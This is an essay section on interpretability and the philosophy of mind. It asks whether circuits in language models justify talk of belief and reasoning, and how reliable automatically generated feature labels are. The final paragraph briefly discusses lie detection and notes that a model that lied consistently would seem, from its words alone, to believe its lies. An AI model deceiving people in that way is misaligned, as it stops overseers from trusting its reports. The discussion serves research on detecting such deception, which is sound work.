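A circuit can explain a model's answer without ruling out an explanation in terms of belief or reasoning. People sometimes argue that the circuit leaves belief and reasoning nothing to explain, but the same argument would show that people have no beliefs, since neurons presumably explain what people say. Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A biologist can explain a neuron's firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, but that doesn't make the channels more real than the firing.

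But a lower-level explanation can still count against a particular mental one. For example, if Claude's two mechanisms for the colour of bananas really are unconnected, it is wrong to explain both by a single belief. This objection depends on the mechanisms being unconnected, not merely on their existence.

### Does the mechanism have to resemble ours?

Llama 3.1 8B adds with something like a set of dials, which people don't use. This difference gives us little reason to deny that the model is adding, because "adding" describes a result that many methods can produce. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly point out that we attribute beliefs and desires to animals without assuming that their brains produce these states exactly as ours do. They argue that the concepts of belief and desire are fairly undemanding and that everyday practice gives us some reason to apply them to models, while claims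 about conscious experience need much more caution.

"Reasoning" is harder because philosophers include different mechanisms in their definitions of it, several of which Millière and Buckner set out. Under Boghossian's, one of the most demanding, a reasoner infers something only if it takes the premises to justify the conclusion. A looser definition requires only a procedure that works the same way whatever its inputs are about, unlike the habit of writing *cat* after *Curiosity killed the*.

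Circuits can show whether a model meets the looser standard. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that learned to follow chains of variables in short programs, where one variable takes its value from another. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts, but its attention heads later passed information along according to the structure of the program, whatever the variables and values were. This network was trained on programs, however. In ordinary language models, a general circuit for logic competes with information the model has learned about the subject of an argument. People are also more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion.

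None of this shows whether a model takes its premises to justify anything, and it isn't clear what a circuit for that would look like. Until someone who holds the demanding view says what would count as taking premises to justify a conclusion, tracing more circuits can't show that a model meets that requirement.

### Do labels on features assume the answer?

Researchers describe circuits with labels like "Texas", "known answer" and "planned word". A critic can fairly ask whether the cognitive description comes from the model or from those labels.

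Feature labels are often less reliable than they look. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers usually have another language model write a feature's label based on the text on which the feature is active. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found many features that didn't behave as their automatic labels suggested, and warns that the features in well-known demonstrations may not be typical.

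*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examined a feature in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct that had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...". If the label were right, turning the feature down should have steadily suppressed such disclaimers, and turning it up should have changed little. The model's answers didn't follow that pattern. When the researchers repeated the labelling blind on the same text, they got two more labels.

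A feature may also correspond to no familiar human concept. Kelly mentions features for the second item in a list and for a statement that contradicts an earlier one. Both are easy to describe in English, so they are weak evidence of unfamiliar concepts. Features that nobody could describe briefly would be better evidence, but researchers are less likely to publish them.

One way to check a label is to replace it with a number. If we call Haiku's Texas features "group 1" and its California features "group 2", suppressing group 1 and activating group 2 still changes *Austin* to *Sacramento*. But only the label "California" lets us predict *Sacramento* in advance, so here the label is a hypothesis that passed a test.

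The label "known answer" is less well supported. Some features with this label were active even when Haiku gave a wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy. The experiments support the claim that these features stop the model from declining to answer, but not the claim that the model knows the answer.

A feature's label also may not show what kind of thing the feature represents. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that a feature might correspond to a concept, to a whole proposition, or to an attitude such as having a goal. Texas is a concept, that Dallas is in Texas is a proposition, and believing and hoping are different attitudes to that proposition. The circuit contains a link from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which might be how the model stores the fact. Researchers would still have to show that the model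 treats it as true that Dallas is in Texas and doesn't merely associate the two places.

### What more circuits could resolve

Some of these disagreements are about how models work, and better experiments could end them. Others would continue even if researchers had traced every circuit.

| Question | Could more circuits answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does a model use one state for a fact in many kinds of answer? | Yes, by changing the state and checking all the answers |
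| Does a general procedure or a shortcut usually produce a certain kind of answer? | Yes, with enough varied prompts |
| Is a feature about a bridge, or about text that mentions the bridge? | Only partly, because on some theories it depends on the training history |
| Is the step from Dallas to Texas reasoning? | No, if people already agree on the mechanism and disagree about whether reasoning requires taking premises to justify a conclusion |
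| Would a lookup table with the same answers have beliefs? | No, because everyone already knows how the table works |

People can still have good reasons for choosing one meaning of a cognitive term over another. For example, someone who wants to predict a model's decisions can use "belief" in the interpretivist sense without examining the model's internals.

To detect lies, a researcher needs to find an internal state that tracks what the model takes to be true and that can differ from what the model says. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker doesn't believe. If a researcher inferred a model's beliefs only from what it says, a model that lied consistently would seem to believe its lies.
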